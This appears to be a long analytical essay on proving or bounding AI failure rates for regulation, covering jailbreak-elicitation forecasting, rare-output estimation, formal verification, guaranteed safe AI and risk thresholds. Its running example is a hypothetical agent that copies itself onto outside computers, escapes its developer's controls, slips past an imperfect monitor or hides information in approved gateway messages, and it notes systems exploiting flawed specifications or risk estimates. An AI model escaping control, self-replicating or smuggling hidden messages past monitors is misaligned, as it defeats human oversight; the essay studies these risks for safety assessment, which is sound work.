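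Their method turns each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It then takes the ten highest scores in the test set and plots each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. If the extreme scores follow the Gumbel distribution, a common statistical pattern, the points lie close to a straight line. Extending that line to a share of one in 100,000 gives a forecast of the highest score among 100,000 requests.

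To check such forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two Claude models and their untuned versions, using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings the figure was 72%, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

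These forecasts are useful, and much better than those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores and came out too low 72% of the time. But they are not bounds, because a developer who reported the forecast as an upper limit would have been wrong about one time in three, compared with one in twenty for a 95% bound. The researchers list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make.

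Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, because researchers can calculate it directly from the model's output probabilities. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 or more answers to each request and checked them for any useful instructions. The average error on the worst request was only a factor of about 1.5.

Because the test does not cover every request, the forecast relies on two assumptions. The ten highest scores must already lie on the straight part of the line, and the requests in use must resemble those in the test. The researchers did not study what happens when the requests differ, and their forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. For the self-copying agent, the first assumption would fail if copying depended on an unusual trigger, such as a particular file on the computer. If none of a thousand test tasks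 included that file, the ten highest scores would have nothing to do with the trigger, and the line through them would give the wrong forecast.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Another line of research tries to measure very small probabilities directly. Wu and Hilton (2024) set up the standard test of such methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used three tiny language models and eight kinds of random input, and selected outputs whose true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They knew these probabilities because they had run each model on 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,500 runs. If none of that many runs produced a given output, the result would support an upper bound of about one in 22,000 on its probability.

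Their better methods used importance sampling, in which the tester looks where failures are likely and then corrects for this. If an input is 1,000 times as common in the tester's sample as in ordinary use, each failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. On average this gives the right answer with far fewer samples, as long as the tester looks everywhere failures occur.

Angell and colleagues applied the idea to larger models and to whole answers. They altered a model's internal activity to create a less safe copy, sampled answers from the copy, and weighted each by how much less likely the original was to give it. The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers could be enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. They also found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when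 they took only its most likely reply, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 random replies to each.

The method depends on the unsafe copy failing in all the ways that the original does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the copy rarely fails in one of these ways, the few such failures it does produce get enormous weights, and the estimate becomes unstable or collapses. If the copy never fails in that way, the estimate is likely to be too low, and the results give no sign of the error. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, don't use a copy. They sample only from the original model, but repeatedly shift their effort towards half-finished answers that seem to be heading for a failure. They judge this from the model's internal activity, so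 the method saves much work only if that activity correctly indicates which answers are heading for a failure.

Importance sampling therefore works well for measuring failures that the tester finds, but much less well for showing that there are none. A sample that over-represents some answers must under-represent others, so if the tester finds no failures and does not otherwise know where they might be, the guaranteed bound is weaker than one from the same number of ordinary tests.

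Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need to find a failure. The tester records the model's internal state just before it chooses an output, splits each state into two parts, and combines the first part from one run with the second part from another. With 65,500 runs this gives 4.3 billion artificial states, and the tester calculates how many would produce the rare output. This assumes that the two parts are independent. The method did worse than importance sampling in their tests, but they had adjusted every method's results using the known true probabilities, which a tester in practice would not have.

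Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without that adjustment. Importance sampling often found no failures among the rarest outputs and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Recombining the internal states tended to give estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest outputs. Overestimates are clearly better than underestimates for a safety regulator, but a method that usually overestimates still has no stated confidence level.

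Parulekar and Liu's own method divides the rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a one-in-a-billion output requires the model to pass nine successive levels, and one in ten of the states that reach each level passes it, the tester can estimate nine probabilities of one in ten and multiply them. To generate new states at each level, the tester needs a mathematical description of the model's internal states. A bell curve did badly at this, with a median tuning error about five times that of a curve with thicker tails. The method's estimates were closer to the truth on average than those from recombined states, but more scattered. Some of the extreme states may also not correspond to any possible input. Parulekar and Liu state that the method does not certify safety.

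The most ambitious approach estimates probabilities without sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use a network's weights to calculate how the spread of possible inputs changes at each layer. Their error was under 30% on probabilities a hundred times lower than ordinary sampling could detect with the same amount of computing. This worked because the networks had random weights, which behave predictably on average, but training removes that randomness. The researchers expect a version for trained networks to need the training history as well as the finished weights. In that case, a regulator could use it only if the developer had kept that history and was willing to hand it over.

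## Using mathematical proof to reach zero

No number of clean tests can bring a bound down to zero. Formal verification can, because it covers every permitted input at once. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a small example. An automated tool studied a neural network that had learned to add, and wrote Python code that did the same job. Tegmark's team then used a verification language called Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data. (The proof covers the Python code, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to run the code instead of the network.)

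Proving something about a network directly is harder. Many networks consist of nodes that add up weighted inputs and then apply a simple rule called a ReLU, which keeps the total if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative. Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs

max(0, x) − 2 × max(0, x − 0.5)

and a rule says that the output must never exceed 0.5. The first ReLU always passes x through. The second has two cases. When x is at most 0.5, it gives zero, so the output is x, which is within the limit. When x is above 0.5, the output works out as 1 − x, which is below 0.5. Two short calculations have covered infinitely many inputs. If the limit were 0.4999, the same reasoning would find a violation at x = 0.5, while a thousand random tests would have an 82% chance of missing it.

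### The ACAS Xu proofs

Each ReLU has two cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to avoid checking most of them. They tried it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its engineers had stored the system's advice in a table of more than two gigabytes and were exploring replacing it with 45 neural networks totalling less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs. It takes five measurements of the two aircraft's positions, headings and speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

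The Reluplex program searches for a counterexample, an input that breaks a stated property. It lets some nodes temporarily violate the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a node into its two cases only after several repairs have failed. Splitting about 10% of the nodes was often enough to resolve the rest. If the program checks every case without finding a counterexample, none exists.

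Katz and colleagues proved two properties on all 42 relevant networks, both stating that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. They proved a third property, about distant and much slower aircraft, on 41 networks, but the program ran out of time on the other four. The program also found an input on which one network disagreed with the original table, a fault that the engineers planned to fix by retraining.

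Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none of those had gone wrong, the rule of three would allow a failure rate of up to two in a million. The proofs leave no such remainder for the properties they cover. (Exact Count, the algorithm that ran out of time on the same kind of network, has a harder job, because it measures what share of inputs fail instead of only asking whether any do.)

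Verification has since become possible for larger networks, but mostly for narrower questions. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won the field's annual competition, can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, typically to prove that tiny changes to one picture cannot change its classification. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the ACAS Xu method to convolutional networks, which are often used for images. Levy and Perl, who favour statistical methods, put the limit of exact verification at a few thousand neurons. That looks too low for questions about a single picture, but nobody has come close to proving a general safety property of a large language model, which can have hundreds of billions of parameters.

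### Where the zero holds

A successful proof reduces the failure probability to zero within a mathematical model of the system, for the property as written, assuming the proof software and the hardware work. *The Singapore Consensus* refers to a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions" in this sense. The ACAS Xu case shows how the model, the written property, and the software and hardware can each go wrong.

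The description covers only the networks. The proofs show what advice a network gives for a set of measurements, but not that the sensors measure correctly, that the drone follows the advice, or that a series of correct turns prevents a collision.

The written property can also be wrong. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested. They later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even if that was to turn. Engineers can drop a property that describes safety poorly, but if it were written into a statute, the developer would have to ask the legislature to change it.

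The Reluplex software used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors and corrected them when they grew, but acknowledged that this "does not guarantee soundness". So the field's best-known proofs are, strictly speaking, very strong evidence that a proof exists. Later tools can reduce this problem by producing a certificate that a separate, much simpler program checks.

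### Guaranteed safe AI

The ACAS Xu proofs concern a network's outputs, but most safety rules are about the consequences of those outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components for extending proof to consequences. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification within the world model and produces a certificate that other people can audit.

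For the self-copying agent, the world model would describe the computers and connections the agent can reach, and the specification would define what counts as a copy on an outside computer. The verifier would have to show that no permitted sequence of actions produces such a copy.

The term "guaranteed" covers a wide range of strengths of assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, and consider only the top three levels strong.

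| Level | What the verifier does | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Runs improvised or standard tests | How the system did on those tests |
| 3–5 | Generates tests automatically, and at the upper levels adapts them to find failures | Examples of failures, if it finds any |
| 6–7 | Samples in a way that would cover every input if it ran forever | An estimate that improves with computing power |
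| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered | A limit that holds after a finite run |
| 9 | Proves an upper bound on the failure probability, which may be zero | A guarantee relative to the world model |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to check | The same guarantee, which people can check for themselves |

A literal zero appears only at levels 9 and 10, and even there it depends on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show in a footnote how quickly errors in the model can weaken this guarantee. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof covering n steps supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n that the system meets its specification. Suppose someone proves that an agent never copies itself, using a model that has a one in a billion chance of being wrong about each task. At ten million tasks a day, the proof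 supports a 99% chance of no copying over a day, but only about 2.6% over a year. The true chance could be much higher, since most errors in the model would not lead to copying, but the proof doesn't establish that.

The simplest applications need only modest models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Harmful advice from a chatbot is much harder to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a powerful system may satisfy an imperfect specification while defeating its purpose.

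### Bounding harm when the true model is unknown

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider the case where several world models, which they call theories, fit the available data and it is unknown which one is correct. Averaging the theories' estimates of risk is unsafe because the correct theory may be in the minority. Using the most pessimistic theory is safe, but it could rule out every action. They propose using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

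The method ranks theories by their probability given the data, and counts a theory as plausible if it holds at least a set share of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and put an action's risk of harm at one in a million, 1% and 40% respectively. With a cut-off of 5%, the third theory drops out and the bound on harm is 1%. With a cut-off of 0.5%, the third theory stays in and the bound rises to 40%.

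The guarantee is that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, the true risk never exceeds this bound, however long the agent runs and whatever action it considers. But the cut-off has to be smaller than the permitted error rate multiplied by the probability assigned to the true theory before any data came in. Someone therefore has to set a lower limit on that starting probability without knowing which theory is true. If the true theory is not on the list, its starting probability is zero and the guarantee does not apply.

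Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation where an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions, and a reward above a certain size caused an explosion that ended the run. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so 95% confidence would require a cut-off below about one in 20,000. The safeguard rejected almost every action when the cut-off was very low, and the agent often caused explosions when it was high. Even a safeguard given the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted actions with up to a 10% risk, because 25 actions at 10% risk carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

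This method could produce a bound of exactly zero if every plausible theory assigned an action zero probability of causing harm, but the bound would still hold only at the stated confidence. The method is also far from practical use. Bengio and colleagues leave several problems open, including how to calculate the probabilities efficiently for realistic theories, how to turn a plain-language description of harm into something measurable, and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in the risk estimate.

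### Objections and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that mathematicians prove things about symbols, not about the physical world. NASA engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Their proof covered bugs in the program, but not a defective transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounted for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

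Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, answers that a model does not have to be exact as long as it errs on the side of caution (Ammann (2025), *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Dickson had argued that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body for years, when the leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann suggests instead checking whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. This check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require predicting the course of an illness.

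Ammann's answer works for that route to harm. Dickson also mentions that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into human cells, which a check on how viruses enter cells would not cover. In general, whether a model errs on the side of caution is an empirical question, and the proof assumes that it does.

Another objection is that large AI models are too complicated to verify. Ammann largely agrees, but points out that the proposal does not require verifying the model itself. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, explains the alternative in a comment on Ammann's post. A large model can calculate by any method, but it must submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification. A simple gatekeeper program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. For a DNA synthesiser, the gatekeeper could just compare each order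 with a list of sequences that a safety board has approved. Ammann thinks the approach suits power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended.

Ammann also says that guaranteed safe AI "does not promise '100% safety'", because a proof may establish only that some risk is below 1%. This is a reasonable defence of the research programme, but it doesn't help a developer who has to satisfy a zero-risk rule.

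Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the obstacles are fundamental, and reports that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, but Katz and colleagues still completed most of their proofs. Many useful cases may therefore be manageable even without a fast method for every case.

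In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one of several methods but thinks many papers overstate what it can do. A commenter on Ammann's post called the programme "vaporware". Another replied that the original paper was less than a year old and that funded projects were under way, but agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet.

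The clearest progress since then has been in finding proofs. Ammann noted that AI systems' success rate on a benchmark of formal mathematics had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. AI systems now also write long, computer-checked proofs of research mathematics. Dickson had expected this kind of improvement, but doubted that AI would help soon enough with building accurate models and writing good specifications. Better provers make the gatekeeper design more practical, but the gatekeeper could still be relying on an inaccurate model or a bad specification.

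### Proving a low failure rate instead

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers of robots and self-driving cars give up on proving that every scenario is safe. The number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary, such as weather, roads and other drivers. The researchers know of nobody who can establish that a self-driving car will never crash in real traffic. They propose proving that the failure probability, averaged over the scenarios the system will meet, is below a threshold, and then lowering the threshold as the system improves.

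Proving that the average failure rate is below a threshold is more realistic for a machine that works among people than proving that every scenario is safe. However, the developer then needs to know how often each scenario occurs, as well as which scenarios can occur. If snow becomes more common, the average failure rate could rise above the threshold, whereas a proof that every scenario is safe still holds if it covered snow. For behaviour that reacts to the system, such as people trying to defeat its safeguards, He and colleagues suggest assuming a reasonable worst case.

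He and colleagues consider their approach about as reliable as a proof covering every scenario. That may be fair if the aim is to win public acceptance for self-driving cars. But the two are not equivalent under a zero-risk rule, because a system can meet the probabilistic standard and still fail in scenarios its developer already knows about.

### The probability of perfection

In 2012, Bev Littlewood, who co-wrote one of the 1993 papers on the limits of testing, and the computer scientist John Rushby developed another way to use probability, based on the chance that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail. This fits a zero-risk rule better than a failure rate does. At any failure rate above zero, the chance of at least one failure keeps growing with use, but a program with a 99% chance of being perfect has at least a 99% chance of never failing.

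Suppose a regulator gives the self-copying agent a 50% chance of being perfect, and believes that if it isn't, it copies itself once in 10,000 tasks. The agent then completes 100,000 independent tests without copying itself. A perfect agent was certain to do this. An imperfect one had a chance of (1 − 1/10,000)^100,000, or about one in 22,000. By Bayes's rule, the probability of perfection is now

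0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/22,000) ≈ 99.995%

The regulator seems to have come very close to establishing zero risk from an ordinary set of tests. But the result depends on assuming that an imperfect agent would fail fairly often.

| Failure rate if imperfect | Chance of passing if imperfect | Probability of perfection after passing | Copies per day if imperfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005% | 99.995% | 1,000 |
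| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 73% | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 90% | 52.5% | 10 |
| 1 in ten million | 99% | 50.25% | 1 |

The last row illustrates Kaur's point that a clean record barely changes the odds when failures are rare. At that failure rate, the regulator would need about 100 million clean tests to become as confident as in the first case. Because a developer can determine the conclusion by choosing the alternative failure rate, a regulator should ask for the calculation at several rates, including very low ones.

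The starting probability needs a justification too. For a short program with a formal proof, 50% may be too low. If a language model gives every output some chance and has no cutoff or filter, the starting probability that it can never produce a banned text should be zero. Bayes's rule can never raise a probability of zero, however many tests the model passes.

Littlewood and Rushby mainly applied the idea to systems with a backup. If an agent tries to copy itself once in 10,000 tasks, and there is a 1% chance that its monitor is imperfect, the probability of an uncaught copy on a given task is at most one in a million. This bound holds even if an imperfect monitor would miss every attempt, so it avoids the mistake of assuming that the agent and the monitor fail independently. It does assume that the agent attempts copies at the same rate whether or not the monitor is perfect. But one in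 a million is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that no copy ever gets through and a 1% chance that up to 1,000 get through every day.

### Whether a proof satisfies a literal zero

A developer who offers a bound admits that the system may sometimes fail, while one who offers a proof claims that it never will, but might be wrong. This difference matters in law because a zero-risk rule forbids any hazard but does not require certainty about whether one exists. Under the Delaney Clause, the FDA could find that a dye caused cancer without being certain that it did. A regulator could likewise accept a proof as sufficient evidence that a system lacks a forbidden property without being certain of every assumption behind the proof.

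However, the proof has to cover what the law forbids. The developer of the self-copying agent could realistically verify a small gateway program that lets out only messages from an approved list. Ammann points to seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel, as evidence that such proofs are feasible. But the statute forbids an agent that can copy itself onto outside computers, and the gateway proof would not cover a second connection that the developer forgot to include or an employee who carries away a disk. The agent might also hide information in its choice of approved messages. To limit that, Ammann suggests proving that each answer is the only correct one, so that the agent can choose only whether to give it or decline.

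A legislature could bring the rule closer to what a proof can establish by requiring the gateway itself: "No agent may run on a computer unless every outgoing connection passes through a verified filter." A proof could establish that the filter works as specified, which would be a literal zero for that component. The remaining uncertainty would be left to inspectors, who could check the connections and the hardware. If the law instead banned copying, a proof would be no better a defence than a probabilistic bound once a copy appeared on an outside computer.

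## Choosing the threshold and the confidence level

If nobody can prove that a system never fails, and the law accepts a bound instead, someone has to choose a threshold, which sets how much failure the public will tolerate, and a confidence level, which sets how often it will tolerate a wrong certificate. A regulator should choose them separately, because no confidence level can make up for a threshold that permits too many failures.

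### Starting from exposure

A failure probability means little unless we know how much the system will be used. Even at one failure per billion queries, a chatbot that answers a billion queries a day fails about once a day. It has a 37% chance of getting through any one day without a failure and about a one in 1,100 chance of getting through a week.

It is easier to start with the number of failures the regulator would tolerate in a year and divide it by the number of tasks in a year to get the threshold. The self-copying agent carries out about 3.65 billion tasks a year, so if the regulator would accept one copy every ten years on average, the threshold is one in 36.5 billion per task. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes 30 years' worth of use without a failure. At that confidence level, any product needs a failure-free record three times as long as the period in which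 one failure is tolerable.

If the agent's workload rises tenfold after approval, the same threshold per task allows ten times as many copies. A regulator can avoid this by limiting the expected number of failures a year across all users, so that the threshold per task falls as use grows.

A developer can also make a failure rate look smaller by choosing a smaller unit. An agent may call its underlying model 1,000 times during one task, so a failure rate of one in a million per call is about one in 1,000 per task. Similarly, a rate of one in a million per user per year means an expected 1,000 failures a year in a product with a billion users. Whatever unit the certificate uses, it should also include the expected yearly total.

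### Limits in other industries

Other industries state their limits in different units. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (Mint, 2026) reports a nuclear figure cited by Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

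| Field | Limit | Unit | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides in US food | 1 in a million | One person's lifetime | That person gets cancer | EPA policy |
| US aircraft | 1 in a billion | Flight-hour | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | Koessler and colleagues |
| UK nuclear plants, "unacceptable" above | 1 in 10,000 | Plant-year | Death of a member of the public | Koessler and colleagues |
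| UK nuclear plants, "broadly acceptable" below | 1 in a million | Plant-year | Death of a member of the public | Koessler and colleagues |
| European nuclear plants | 1 in 10 million | Year | Plant failure | Russell, in Mint |

The aviation limit is one in a billion per hour of flight, while the food limit is one in a million over a lifetime. Someone who flies 100 hours a year for 70 years spends 7,000 hours in the air, so at the aviation limit their lifetime risk from a single type of failure is seven in a million, which is above the food limit. The lower nuclear level is also one in a million, but per year. Spread over 70 years, the food limit is about one in 70 million a year, so the lower nuclear level is 70 times looser.

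Aviation regulators reached one in a billion per flight-hour by dividing the total risk they would allow among the possible failures. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures of aircraft systems. The regulators therefore aimed for no more than one serious accident per ten million flight-hours from all such failures together. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, which left one in a billion for each.

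Levy and Perl use the same figure in their braking example, but they apply it to the whole system and divide it among the conditions that could cause a failure. They multiply the failure rate in each condition by the share of driving hours in which it occurs, and the results must add up to no more than one in a billion per hour. Suppose glare affects 5% of driving hours, a scratched lens affects 1% and sensor noise affects all of them. The regulator could allow hourly failure rates of 5, 25 and 0.5 in a billion respectively, because the weighted rates add up to exactly one in a billion. But a driver who never replaces a scratched lens would face about 26 times that risk in every hour on the road. A threshold for the average user may therefore need a second limit for the user most at risk.

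### Russell's limit on extinction risk

In an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Russell proposed a threshold for extinction, the most extreme harm. He started from an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, one in ten million a year, and said that because extinction is worse, its acceptable chance "has got to be" between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

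Russell gave another reason in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He said the risk from AI should be no greater than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, and that people would accept something closer to one in 100 million a year. Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth very roughly once in 100 million years, so both arguments lead to a similar limit.

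His estimates of how far AI exceeds the limit are less consistent. He told Whitworth that current systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a risk of about 0.1% a year. In New Delhi two months later, he said the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". That matches a risk of 10% to 50% set against a limit of one in 100 million. (Set against the nuclear limit he had just mentioned, a factor of ten million would already mean certain extinction.)

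Part of the difference probably comes from the units. The limit is per year, but AI executives usually give a single probability with no time period, such as the 10% that Whitworth attributes to Google's Sundar Pichai. If that 10% is spread evenly over ten years, it is about 1% a year, or a million times Russell's looser limit. Converting to an annual rate changes the multiple a great deal, but the risk is still far above the limit on any of these estimates.

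Few people defend a 10% risk as acceptable. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that almost nobody would tolerate it from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. People mostly disagree about whether the estimates are right. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who shared a panel with Russell in New Delhi, told Mint that she did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years", though she wanted more work on reducing the risks.

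Another objection is that the event is too vague to regulate. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, breaks risk down into a hazard, what is exposed to it and how vulnerable that is. He complains that "AI" is not a precise hazard, and asks what outcomes could be as bad as extinction. Russell's limit avoids the question about other outcomes because it refers only to extinction. But the hazard is still imprecise, because Russell doesn't specify whether the limit applies to one model, one company or the whole world. If 100 systems each reached a limit of one in 100 million a year, and their risks were independent, the total risk would be about one in a million a year.

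The nuclear comparison also fails to show how much stricter the limit should be. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a one in 100 million annual chance of extinction means 82 expected deaths a year, and one in a billion means about eight. A meltdown that would kill 10,000 people and has a one in ten million chance of happening each year averages one death every thousand years. Measured by expected deaths, Russell's limit is therefore much looser than the nuclear one. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses the same multiplication to argue for safety research, saying that mathematicians who reduced the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million expected lives. Anyone who also counts future generations would want an even lower limit.

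The asteroid comparison has the opposite weakness, because nobody benefits from asteroids. People accept some risk from cars and medicines because they are useful. If advanced AI could cure diseases or prevent other disasters, a limit somewhat above the background risk might be reasonable. Russell replies that the people who would die have not consented to the risk.

The most serious practical objection is that nobody could verify compliance. Testing the self-copying agent against a limit of one in a million a year would take three million years, and testing it against Russell's limit would take 100 times as long. Russell conceded in his testimony that it is "very difficult" to put any percentage on extinction risk, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. As a condition for release, his limit would work much like a ban unless the developer had a proof or a very strong argument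 from the system's design.

Russell might not mind uncertainty about the exact limit. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he asked for "a barrier across the track" that a developer could pass only after demonstrating the necessary safety properties. His figures make a good case that a 10% risk is intolerable, whether the right limit is one in 100 million or one in a million. They are much less useful as a threshold for a certificate, where the exact number determines who passes.

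### Research on thresholds for advanced AI

Koessler and colleagues recommend using such numbers less directly. They distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which is an ability that triggers extra safety measures. In their view, a company should define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

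Suppose a regulator will accept a one in 1,000 chance a year that an agent able to copy itself causes serious damage. Analysts estimate that such an agent has a 1% chance a year of escaping its developer's controls, and that an escape would cause serious damage one time in five. The combined risk is one in 500 a year, twice the limit. The ability to copy itself then becomes a capability threshold, and an agent that reaches it needs safeguards that at least halve the risk. Testers only have to check whether an agent can copy itself, which is easier than estimating the whole risk each time.

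Koessler and colleagues think companies have tended to set capability thresholds by asking only whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm. A threshold set this way resembles a property ban, except that the property triggers safeguards instead of a prohibition. Ignoring the likelihood of harm can make the threshold too strict, because criminals may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

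Koessler and colleagues argue for risk thresholds mainly because they refer directly to the harm that people care about. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also let companies treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently, and a limit on risk leaves developers free to adopt better safeguards as they appear. But Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable and that a fixed limit gives a company an incentive to produce a low estimate. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions, not determine them, until the estimates improve.

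Several industries use a scheme with two thresholds. An activity may not go ahead if its risk is above the upper threshold, and the operator doesn't have to reduce the risk further if it is below the lower one. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics call that phrase vague, but the scheme has an advantage over a single limit because a developer whose risk is just below the upper threshold still has to reduce it.

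Newer work suggests that the field has not moved much closer to stating acceptable risk in numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists setting risk criteria and deciding what risk to accept among the unresolved problems. Aviation has a numerical limit, but developers of advanced AI mostly use capability thresholds or marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to an existing danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0% for stating its risk tolerance at least partly in numbers. The framework referred only to "severe harm", which it did not define.

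A system can add little risk relative to a baseline and still have a large total risk. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers often compare an AI system with existing people or software that nobody ever formally certified. Being no riskier than this baseline makes the system safe only if the baseline was safe. Small permitted increases also accumulate if developers always compare each model with the previous one. Ten releases that each add 0.01 percentage points to a risk raise it by 0.1 points.

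### What a confidence level covers and costs

At a 95% confidence level, the testing procedure passes a system whose failure rate is above the threshold at most 5% of the time. The share of certificates that are wrong can be higher than 5%, because it also depends on which systems developers submit.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 agents for certification at a threshold of one in a million. A hundred of them never copy themselves, and the other 900 copy themselves at a rate just above the threshold. To be certified, an agent must complete three million tests without copying itself. All the safe agents pass, and so do about 45 of the others, so 31% of the certificates are wrong. Levy and Perl describe α as the probability that the true failure rate exceeds the certified threshold, which a reader could easily take as a statement about one certified agent. In this example α is 5%, but the probability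 that a certified agent exceeds the threshold is 31%.

If the 900 copied themselves at ten times the permitted rate instead, almost certainly none would pass.

Higher confidence is cheap, because the number of tests depends on the logarithm of 1/α.

| Confidence level | Clean tests for a threshold of 1 in a million | Clean tests for a threshold of 1 in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.0 million | 30 million |
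| 99% | 4.6 million | 46 million |
| 99.9% | 6.9 million | 69 million |
| 99.9999% | 13.8 million | 138 million |

At a threshold of one in a million, each tenfold cut in α adds 2.3 million tests. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9999% reduces the rate of wrong certificates 50,000-fold and takes 4.6 times as much testing, while lowering the threshold tenfold takes ten times as much. Scientists often use 95% by convention, but a regulator has little reason to accept it when a wrong certificate could lead to deaths.

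The extra confidence makes it harder for a good system to pass. If the threshold is one failure in a million tasks, an agent that copies itself once in ten million tasks is ten times better than required. It has a 74% chance of completing 3 million tests without a failure, but only a 25% chance of completing 13.8 million. A regulator who raises the confidence level should therefore let developers plan a longer test that permits a few failures.

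### Why the two numbers do not combine

A developer who claims a failure probability "below one in a billion, at 95% confidence" could greatly understate the risk by telling the public that it is one in a billion, because the claim may be false. Suppose the claim has a 95% chance of being true, although a confidence level alone doesn't justify that reading. If the system fails once in 1,000 uses whenever the claim is false, the overall chance of failure on the next use is about 5% of one in 1,000, or one in 20,000, which is 50,000 times the risk the public was told.

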